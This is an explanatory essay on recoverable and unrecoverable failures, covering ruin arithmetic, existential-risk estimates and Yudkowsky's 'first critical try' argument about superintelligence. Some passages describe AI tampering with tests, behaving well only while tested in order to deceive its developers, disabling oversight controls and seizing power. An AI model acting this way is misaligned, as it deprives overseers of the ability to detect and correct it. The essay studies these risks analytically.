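# Recoverable and unrecoverable failures in decisions about AI risk

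## What makes a failure recoverable

A programmer whose code crashes reads the error message, changes a line and compiles the program again. The programmer loses a few minutes and usually learns something. But after a space probe launches, nobody can reach it to replace a valve, and if it goes silent near Mars, its engineers may never learn for certain what went wrong.

A failure is recoverable if the people affected can still notice what happened, repair it and try again, and unrecoverable if it destroys that ability. Most technologies became safe through recoverable failures, because people survived them and changed the design. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes this as humanity's historical strategy against threats, which is to mostly allow innovation and respond to problems as they arise. He names asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change as cases that strained the strategy,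 but thinks that for each there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

Some arguments about AI hold that certain failures of very capable systems would be unrecoverable for humanity as a whole. If so, trial and error would stop working when people most need it. Much of the disagreement over these arguments comes from people using "failure" and "try" to mean different things.

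### Whose failure, and at what

Calling a failure unrecoverable means little without saying who failed and what they wanted. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, for example, apparently crashed in 1999. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI, recalls that more than a hundred million dollars and many careers were at stake, and that tests on Earth can only approximate what a craft meets in the Martian atmosphere. NASA could no longer land that particular craft, but the loss was only a setback for exploring Mars, where NASA has since landed other craft, and humanity at large barely noticed it.

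A single project can involve both recoverable and unrecoverable failures. If a company that makes athletic shoes designs a bad shoe, customers return it and the company can design a better one. But the company itself usually gets only one run, because once it runs out of its investors' money, it can't use what it learned from the last bad shoe. Two people who disagree about whether "we" get many tries or one may therefore both be right, if one is talking about the shoe and the other about the company.

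In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified risks by their scope (how many people they affect) and their intensity (how badly they affect each person). He called a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples them in ways that radically reduce their chance of living the life they want.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
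|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |

"Endurable" is slightly weaker than "recoverable", because a person can learn to live with a loss that nobody will ever repair, and Bostrom would call that loss endurable. Bostrom lists poisonous foods among the hazards that people learned to manage by trial and error. A person who died from eating a poisonous mushroom learned nothing, but the neighbours learned to avoid it. A group can therefore learn from failures that are unrecoverable for its members, provided that someone outside the failure observes it. Failures in the bottom right cell of the table leave nobody outside to learn from them.

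### Three ways to lose the second try

The clearest case of an unrecoverable failure is one that kills everyone who would correct the mistake. When a test pilot dies in a crash, the design team can still study the wreckage and improve the next prototype, but human extinction would leave no one to use the lesson.

People can also survive a failure and understand exactly what went wrong, but lose the power to do anything about it. Bostrom's examples are a lifetime prison sentence for an individual and permanent enslavement for a people. Writers on AI often group death and disempowerment together. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, for example, refers to an AI's ability to "kill/disempower all humans". The grouping is reasonable when the question is whether anyone gets to try again. But death is permanent, while prisoners have escaped and occupied countries have regained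 their independence, so anyone who calls a loss of power permanent also needs to explain why nobody could regain that power.

In other cases the people are alive and free, but the failure has broken the tool they would have used to fix it. In 1982 controllers on Earth sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update that accidentally overwrote the program for pointing its antenna, and no later correction could reach it. AI developers likewise depend on tools, chiefly those for monitoring a system, retraining it or switching it off. Damage to the monitoring tools may be the worst, because developers who can't see that a system is misbehaving have no reason to retrain it or switch it off, even if they still can.

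One kind of loss can lead to another. An AI system that disabled its developers' controls might go on to take power from people more widely, and might then kill them. If the developers had a second, independent way to shut the system down, they could stop this sequence at the first step, and the failure would be an ordinary accident.

### Degrees of recovery

Strictly speaking, every failure causes some permanent loss. A shoemaker who ruins a pair of shoes can't get back the leather or the afternoon spent on them. People call this failure recoverable because the loss is small compared with what the shoemaker has left, so recoverability is a matter of degree.

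Whether a failure is recoverable depends as much on time as on the size of the harm. People must be able to correct the failure faster than the harm grows, so the same mistake may be recoverable for an institution that acts within months and unrecoverable for one that needs decades. The ozone layer thinned gradually, which gave governments time to negotiate the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. Nielsen describes the treaty as a standard example used by people who expect AI safety to develop alongside capability. He replies that this expectation assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. He thinks responding to problems as they arise will work well in the short term but is much harder to defend as a strategy over the medium term.

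Humanity can recover from a disaster, but the people who recover are often not the people who suffered it. Bostrom's grid classes a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as an endurable global risk, since humanity could eventually recover. He adds that endurable doesn't mean acceptable, and that such events would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so consigns historical violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Bostrom's caveat answers part of this objection, but the rest is a fair warning about calling such disasters "recoverable".

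It can also be hard to tell which of the grid's two columns a failure belongs in while it is still unfolding. Nielsen describes a spectrum from catastrophes, which might "only" kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, to extinction. A catastrophe near the first end could still lead to extinction by setting off war, a breakdown of infrastructure or ecological collapse, so someone living through its first year wouldn't know which kind of failure it was.

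Whether a failure is recoverable is a separate question from how likely it is. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water contains deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, but people sensibly drink anyway because the chance is so small. An unrecoverable failure is a serious worry only when there is also some reason to think it reasonably likely.

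People have to judge whether a failure would be recoverable before it happens, using what they know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because decision-makers have only their present knowledge to go on.

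### Alignment, superintelligence and existential catastrophe

**Alignment** means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what its developers or users intend. Alignment failures vary in severity. A coding assistant that tampers with a test to make its program look correct is misaligned, but its user can usually find the tampering and undo it. Some writers use the word for a much lower standard that concerns only the largest failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept any method that yields a powerful and useful system with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Critics who think "alignment is too difficult" refers to imperfect manners or disputed moral dilemmas have the wrong standard in mind.

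*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises readers to ask whether to rush ahead with building superintelligence at all before asking whose intentions count. It argues that the first question is more urgent, and that talking about who should direct a safe superintelligence encourages people to treat it as a prize.

A **superintelligence** is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nielsen's description adds the ability to act in the physical world and excludes the chatbots in wide use when he wrote, in April 2025. He offers the game of Go as a narrow preview. Ke Jie, one of the strongest human players ever, called the program AlphaGo Master a "God of Go". People usually get a second try after a failure because they can outthink or overpower whatever has gone wrong, but they might be able to do neither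 against a superintelligence.

An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This includes some futures in which people survive, such as those Bostrom calls "crunches", where human life continues in some form but can never develop further. An existential catastrophe is by definition unrecoverable for humanity and its long-term prospects, but not every unrecoverable failure is an existential catastrophe. The loss of the lander was unrecoverable for its mission but didn't affect anyone's survival.

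Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a scenario that connects the three terms. People build a superintelligence and tell it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The mistake is a badly specified instruction, which a programmer would ordinarily correct on the second attempt.

### How the argument developed

The AI argument grew out of a general claim about existential risks. "Our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error," Bostrom wrote in 2002, because such a disaster leaves no opportunity to learn from it. He concluded that people must foresee new kinds of threat and act before suffering from them, even if this requires considerable moral and economic sacrifices. He doubted that existing institutions and intuitions would help much, because they had been shaped by experience with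 survivable disasters. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways intelligent life might end suddenly, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He offered this order only as a basis for discussion.

Bostrom qualified the paper's argument in a footnote, noting that smaller meteor impacts help people estimate the probability of one that would destroy the species. Milder versions of a disaster can therefore provide information about the worst version, an idea that later became a subject in its own right. He thought, however, that most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent.

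In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky argued that alignment must work on the "first critical try", the first time an AI system is capable of disempowering humanity. He attributed most of the danger to that requirement. He wrote that human scientists could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives the book's subtitle as *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The Astral Codex Ten review describes a disagreement over how to talk about the danger. Incrementalists favour a moderate tone that preserves relations with industry, academia and government, while MIRI believes the public is ready for a blunt message. According to the reviewer, both camps sincerely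 hold their positions, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

The dispute resumed in 2026, this time largely over what "only one try" means. Yudkowsky complained that critics kept taking the phrase to mean that nobody can learn anything from earlier systems. He denied ever having meant this and suggested the term "irretrievability" instead. Some participants replied that his older wording had invited the misreading. Others said the open question was how much researchers can learn about stronger systems from experiments on weaker ones.

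Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that humanity could not try again if it were dead or permanently disempowered. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people are on course to build superintelligence without knowing how to align it, and that lessons from systems too weak to be dangerous won't carry over well enough. Others favor iterative deployment, which means releasing more capable systems in steps and learning from each. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by working up through lower-stakes trials that resemble the real event. He treats whether AI allows this as a separate question from whether a critical try exists. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes using AI systems of roughly human ability to do alignment research. The equivalent of 10,000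 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, might do far more of this research in months than the field has done so far. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) rejects the premise, arguing that humans aren't powerful enough to build a weapon that annihilates everyone and that they can recover from their errors of design or judgement. Nielsen accepts the danger but attributes it to the destructive technologies that superintelligence would help people discover, which would remain a threat even if every AI system did what its developers wanted.

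## The arithmetic of repeated risks and ruin

An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses can't know which of them will burn down this year, but it can predict fairly well how many will. If each house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down, about a hundred will, and the insurer can set its premiums to match. The insurer relies on the law of large numbers, a theorem about independent bets. As the number of bets grows, their average result gets closer to the expected value, which is the sum of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

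One person who bets many times can rely on the same law. Someone who wins three dollars on heads and loses two on tails gains an average of fifty cents a toss, and after a thousand tosses will very probably be hundreds of dollars ahead. But a player who starts with only two dollars has an even chance of losing them on the first toss, and would then have no money to bet on the other 999.

**Ruin** is a loss after which a gambler can make no further bets. It is the gambling version of an unrecoverable failure. Averages are a good guide to repeated bets only if the gambler can keep betting.

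### Many gamblers and one gambler

There are two ways to average a gamble. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) distinguishes an ensemble average, which covers many individuals at one moment, from a time average, which follows one individual over many moments. A process is ergodic if the two averages agree in the long run. Many statistical methods assume ergodicity, but according to the paper this assumption is rarely justified in real systems.

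The physicist Ole Peters devised a coin toss in which the average growth across players differs from one player's average growth over time, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats it. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5% a round.

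Suppose many players each start with 100 dollars and toss the coin 100 times. Their final wealth averages about 13,000 dollars. But a player with fifty heads and fifty tails finishes with about fifty cents, and only 14% of players finish with more than they started with. The average is high because a few players with unusually many heads hold nearly all the money.

In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), Peters argues that someone deciding whether to gamble has no reason to care how they would fare in a parallel universe. They will live through one sequence of results, so they need to know how their own wealth will grow over time. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) turns this into the rule that a gamble is worth taking if the player's long-run growth rate is positive. The coin toss fails that test even though its average result is attractive.

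The ordinary average works if the stakes are a fixed number of dollars and the player can always cover them. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which Peters wrote with the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, shows that when gains and losses multiply, the player should look at the expected logarithm of wealth. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had used the same quantity in 1956 to work out what share of their money a gambler should stake on each bet in a long series of favourable ones. For Peters's coin, the Kelly rule says to stake a quarter of one's wealth each time, so that it grows by about 0.6% a round. A player who stakes half breaks even in the long run, and one who stakes everything slowly goes broke.

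The Kelly rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a bettor who follows the rule never stakes everything on a bet that could lose all of it. Someone who treated death like losing all their money would never cross a road, because crossing carries a small chance of being killed. The rule is good advice about money, but people need some other way to decide how much risk of death to accept.

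Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, uses a casino to explain how an average across many people differs from one person's average over time. If a hundred people gamble for one day each and the twenty-eighth loses everything, the twenty-ninth can still play. If one person gambles for a hundred days and loses everything on day 28, that person can't play on day 29. Humanity is like the single gambler, because there are no other humanities to average over.

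### The ladder

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but one rung kills everyone in the world, and nobody knows which. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new rung has a 10% chance of being the fatal one. A climber who starts with one dollar then faces these prospects:

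| Rungs climbed | Payoff if alive | Expected payoff | Chance of being alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 dollars | 4.50 dollars | 90% |
| 5 | 3,125 dollars | 1,845 dollars | 59% |
| 10 | 9.8 million dollars | 3.4 million dollars | 35% |
| 20 | 95 trillion dollars | 12 trillion dollars | 12% |

Each rung multiplies the money by five, and the climber has a 90% chance of surviving to collect it, so the expected payoff grows 4.5-fold per rung. A climber who cared only about expected money would therefore never stop, and would almost certainly die. The same climber would keep going at any risk of death below 80% per rung.

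The calculation goes wrong by treating death as a payoff of zero dollars, no worse than going broke. It also treats each extra dollar as worth as much as the last, which few people believe. Suppose instead that each rung adds the same amount to the climber's wellbeing. If the climber's life on the ground is already worth more than nine times that amount, they should refuse even the first rung, because a 10% chance of losing that life outweighs a 90% chance of improving it by one rung. So expected value can still be a sensible guide to decisions that risk ruin, if it includes everything the climber stands to lose.

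Another problem with the AI version is that the climbers keep the money while everyone shares the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the book's website, describes how this might look to an OpenAI researcher who believes the danger is real. The researcher might reason that the company (or Google) will probably destroy the world even if they refuse to work there, and that by accepting they at least earn a large salary first. The page attributes only part of the labs' behaviour to this kind of reasoning, and puts more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risks.

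### Surviving many tries

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge that has started to rise. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline. A driver who made the jump a hundred times would have a 37% chance of surviving.

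If each try carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Risk per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The total risk from repeating an action depends on whether the individual risks are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unfamiliar kind of berry is deadly to everyone. Someone who eats a hundred of them still faces a total risk of only about 1%, because if the first berry is safe, the rest are too. A new technology could be like the drawbridge, with a separate chance of disaster each time, or like the berry, where the danger depends on a single unknown fact.

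Where the risks are independent and never shrink, ruin is certain in the end. To have a chance of avoiding it, people would have to make each try safer than the last, and even this may not be enough. If the risk on try *n* is 0.1/*n*, so that the first try carries a 10% risk, the second 5% and the third 3.3%, the chance of surviving forever is still zero. But if the risk is 0.1/*n*², so that the second try carries 2.5% and the third 1.1%, the chance of surviving forever is about 84%.

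The difference comes from the sum of the risks. When each risk is small, the chance of surviving all of them is roughly *e* raised to the power of minus their sum. The sum of 0.1/*n* grows without limit, though very slowly, so the chance of survival falls towards zero. The sum of 0.1/*n*² never exceeds 0.165, so the chance of survival stays above zero. In general, the chance of surviving endless independent tries stays above zero only if the risks have a finite sum and no single try is certain to be fatal.

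Nobody will make endless tries, and in the 0.1/*n* case ruin can take a long time to arrive. The chance of survival is still 59% after a hundred tries and 24% after a million. For any realistic number of tries, it helps to set a limit on the sum of the risks. To keep a 90% chance of survival, people can take risks that add up to about 0.105 over all the tries they will ever make, and a single try at 10% would use up nearly all of that.

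People can stay within such a budget by stopping or by learning quickly. If the first try carries a 1% risk and people learn enough to make each later try a tenth less risky than the one before, the risks of an endless series of tries add up to 10%, and the chance of surviving them all is about 90%. This would be hard to sustain, because people would have to keep cutting the risk by the same proportion after the easy improvements had run out, using only lessons from tries they survived. It would be harder still if each new system also brought new ways to fail, since these would add to the total however well people had dealt with the old ones.

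### Thorstad's objection

These totals can mislead someone who wants to know how much good a particular safety measure would do. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which gives about 10¹⁶ future lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives.

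Thorstad points out that this only works if the reduction is in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, the risk in each would have to be under about two in a million. (He gives 1.6 in a million, though his formula yields 1.8.) The estimates he cites for the present century are mostly between 15% and 20%. Bostrom's tiny reduction could therefore require making every century about a hundred thousand times safer than this one.

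Thorstad prefers to look at period risk, the risk within one century, because people alive now have little control over risks a million centuries away. If every century carries the same risk *r*, humanity will last 1/*r* centuries on average. Reducing this century's risk by *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries, adds *f*/*r* centuries to that average. At a risk of 20% a century, a reduction of one percentage point adds five years. Removing this century's risk entirely adds one century, whatever *r* is.

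A given reduction in today's risk is therefore worth less the more dangerous the future is, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad applies this to an earlier estimate for a 250-billion-dollar programme against biological catastrophes. The original model assumed a 2% chance of such a catastrophe each century and gave a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. If the programme affects only the present century and the risk from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to 250 dollars, compared with his benchmark of about 100 dollars for the best global health charities.

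The ladder example supports Thorstad's argument. Making one of the twenty rungs perfectly safe raises the chance of surviving the climb only from 12% to 13.5%, whereas cutting the risk on every rung from 10% to 1% raises it to 82%. Thorstad's figure is therefore the right one for deciding how to spend money on the next rung, but choosing a rule for the whole climb, such as when to stop, requires the cumulative figure. His argument does not reduce the danger of a long series of 10% risks.

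Thorstad's low valuations also depend on the risk staying constant, which means that the risks have no finite sum and humanity is certain to die out. He acknowledges that surviving this century would be worth far more under what he calls the Time of Perils hypothesis, in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He doubts the hypothesis, but even someone who shares his doubts may not be able to ignore it. A 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one would be enough to make a one-percentage-point reduction today worth about a hundred centuries instead of five years. But nearly all of that value comes from an unlikely and enormous payoff, as it does on the ladder's upper rungs, so anyone who distrusts the climber's reasoning has some reason to distrust this argument too.

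Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but by his own figures, reducing it still has considerable value. For a population of ten billion, the extra five years come to fifty billion years of human life.

### When there is no track record

All of these calculations take the probabilities as given. An insurer can get them from records of past fires, but there are no such records for the end of the world. *Why machines will still not rule the world* warns that Peters's coin, with its known odds, doesn't generalise to real complex systems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that risk management normally relies on rough and disputed expert judgements, and that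 people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is itself a choice.

*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. It says that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei's figure is at least ten thousand times higher, but the two can't be compared directly, because engineers have built thousands of bridges, while the same source says that the AI figures are guesses and may be nonsense. Still, the gap shows that AI developers are far from able to offer the assurance that people expect of a bridge.

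At the other extreme, some experts claim that a disaster is almost impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing fears that the Large Hadron Collider might create a dangerous black hole. The risk could be ignored if that number were right, but the chance that someone made a mistake in arriving at it is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

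Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this observation into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe, and let *A* mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* given *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is correct. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

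The chance of a serious flaw in the report is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine an influential safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. The argument had about thirty steps and put the risk below two in a billion a year. Even if each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. Other researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger was underestimated.

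The hardest number to estimate is P(*X* given not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this is in effect the risk someone would assign if they had never seen the argument. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. They calculate that if society would accept no more than a thousand expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume so low a figure without a substantive argument for it, though a critic could reply that nobody has a substantive argument for a higher one either.

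Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be completely certain that doing so won't destroy the world. Where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel out. A related worry, known as Pascal's mugging, is that anyone could demand any precaution by claiming a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this worry is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

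For the same reason, the formula currently matters less for AI than for colliders. Allowing for a small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10%. The formula would matter much more if a developer claimed to have shown that a powerful system was almost certainly safe.

Additional safety arguments can reduce the danger of relying on a flawed one. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The same arithmetic supports using several safeguards together. In both cases it depends on independence, and arguments that share a mistaken assumption can all fail at once.

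### The atmosphere and the lithium

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares two calculations from the history of nuclear weapons, one that had to be right and another that was badly wrong. In 1946 physicists returned to a worry from before the first atomic test, asking whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. This depended on whether nuclear reactions in the heated air would release energy faster than the air lost it. The physicists correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

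Someone applying the formula in 1946 would have had to decide how far to trust that conclusion. Suppose they put the chance of a serious flaw at one in a hundred, and the chance of ignition given a flaw at one in a thousand. The overall risk would then have been one in 100,000, which amounts to over 20,000 expected deaths with more than two billion people alive, even without counting future generations. Both inputs are invented, and someone who put each at one in ten would have got a risk of 1%. The formula doesn't determine which estimates are right, but it shows that "the calculation rules it out" was not a sufficient answer.

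Castle Bravo shows how wrong such experts could be. In March 1954 the United States tested this thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen says its designers expected about 6 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. It contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers had believed that only the lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but the lithium-7 reacted too and contributed most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and, according to Nielsen, seriously exposed more than a thousand people. He adds that the total death toll is disputed.

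Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to an error of calculation, because two pieces of software used different units. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Castle Bravo was an error of model, because the designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction that mattered. Rechecking their calculations would not have helped.

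This makes it easier to believe that the physicists of 1946 could also have missed something. But their calculation could tolerate more error. The designers of Castle Bravo had to predict a specific yield, and were off by a factor of about two and a half. The ignition calculation only had to show that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and if the margin was wide enough, an error of that size would have made no difference. Castle Bravo is therefore strong evidence that good physicists can overlook a reaction, but weaker evidence that an oversight in 1946 would have been fatal. A second team using different methods could have tested the margin, though this would have caused some delay.

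## The argument that alignment must work on the first critical try

The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere had to get the answer right before anyone tested one. They mostly understood the physics and could recheck their calculations as often as they liked. Yudkowsky thinks the developers of a superintelligence will also have to be right in advance, but about a system they understand far less. He made this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022 and again, with Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In May 2026 he defended it against critics in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.

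Yudkowsky and Soares's book divides time into two periods. Before, AI could not kill everyone if it tried, and After, it could. (MIRI's online supplement to the book discusses the division at greater length.) In these terms the argument has four premises:

1. At some point AI will be able to kill everyone, or permanently disempower them, if it tries. (Empirical.)
2. From then on, people are safe only if AI doesn't try, and developers will have tested their methods for ensuring this only on AI that could not have succeeded. (Nearly true by definition.)
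3. Conditions After differ from conditions Before in ways that will probably make those methods fail. (Empirical.)
4. If the methods fail, nobody will be left to learn from the failure and try again. (Nearly true by definition, provided that the failure leads AI to try.)

Without the premise about changed conditions, the argument shows only that humanity will face a critical try. Someone could accept that and still expect the try to go well.

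### Where people can disagree

If AI could kill everyone despite all human defences, people would stay alive only as long as it didn't try. When AI first has this ability, nobody can have already tested an alignment method on AI that has it. Critics gain little by disputing either claim.

Critics can dispute whether such AI will exist, as the IEET essay does. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives examples, such as a system that can design self-replicating nanomachines and pay someone to mix the ingredients, or one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. People might also choose not to build such systems even if they could. In 2022, Yudkowsky doubted that such restraint could last, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. MIRI nevertheless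 now argues for an international halt, and its staff have helped draft a treaty.

People also disagree about whether a misaligned AI would try to take over. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a system might cheat at its tasks, or apply its training badly in new situations, without seeking power. People could survive that kind of failure even After. Yudkowsky answered that being able to imagine a mild error doesn't make the severe ones less fatal. This reply is enough to show that a critical try exists, but the chance of failing it still depends on how many alignment failures would involve power-seeking.

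Another commenter asked whether "one shot" means anything. Extinction is always irreversible, so every extinction risk would seem to offer only one shot, including an asteroid on course for Earth. The best reply was that a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. If a mission to deflect the asteroid fails, people can send another as long as they have time. But if they rely on a shield close to Earth, they find out whether it works only when the asteroid hits it. Launching a superintelligence is like relying on the shield, because the system could stop anyone from launching a better one.

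Most of the disagreement is about the change in conditions. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?*, a short forum post, treats this as a separate problem from having only one try. The argument depends on both problems, because developers with unlimited tries could get past any change in conditions by trial and error, and one try would be enough if conditions never changed, since methods that had worked before would still work.

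Yudkowsky expects a large change mainly because a capable AI can work out which period it is in. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they would steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing would be worthwhile. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a political example. A country could test whether Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of his home town, but his behaviour there would be little guide to what he would do with an army, because his neighbours could still beat him up or deny him the job.

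Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared this with rocketry in a comment on the post. Rockets don't try to detect whether they are being tested. He asked readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is always 1 in tests and becomes 0 only when astronauts are aboard. Many other calculations depend on this variable, and the engineers can't read the code. They could learn little about the first crewed flight from successful tests, however many they ran.

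Conditions could change even if AI did not try to deceive anyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that more intelligent systems have new options and new ways of thinking, so some problems will appear only at dangerous levels of ability. He guesses that one problem, an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers, is about average in how early it appears, which would mean that about half of the problems appear later. The estimate of half rests entirely on this guess and is only illustrative.

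*AI as a science* uses Newton's mechanics to argue that even a good theory might not bridge the gap. Newton's theory made very accurate predictions for centuries, but it would miss the target if used to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. Examples like this are good reasons to expect some change in conditions, but establishing how large the change will be, and how many alignment methods would still work after it, requires evidence about AI.

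### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky uses three historical cases to show how projects with one try go wrong. Each is a reply to a particular reason for optimism.

Yudkowsky uses Viking 1 to answer people who expect to correct mistakes as they appear. The lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected something to go wrong and had made it able to receive new software by radio. Controllers sent an update to save the battery, but it overwrote the lander's antenna program. They guessed where the antenna might be pointing and tried to reach the lander, but never did. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The link let controllers change the lander's software from Earth, but the lander was still too far away for anyone to repair it when the link failed.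 Likewise, developers can correct an AI only while their tools for retraining it or shutting it down still work.

The case is less discouraging than it sounds. Six years is a long life for a lander, and one commenter noted that the controllers had little time, because a completely flat battery would have ended the mission anyway. They had to choose between a risky repair and a lander that was already failing. The loss shows that a repair mechanism can fail, and that using it can cause the failure, but it doesn't show that such mechanisms are seldom worth having.

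Yudkowsky uses the example of Mars Observer to answer people who trust in experience, testing and sound theory. NASA launched the $813 million probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines during the long flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and chemistry, and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but no chamber on Earth could reproduce eleven months without gravity. Yudkowsky grants that this knowledge is why the mission came so close to success. He argues that it still wasn't enough, and that AI developers know far less about their systems than NASA knew about valves.

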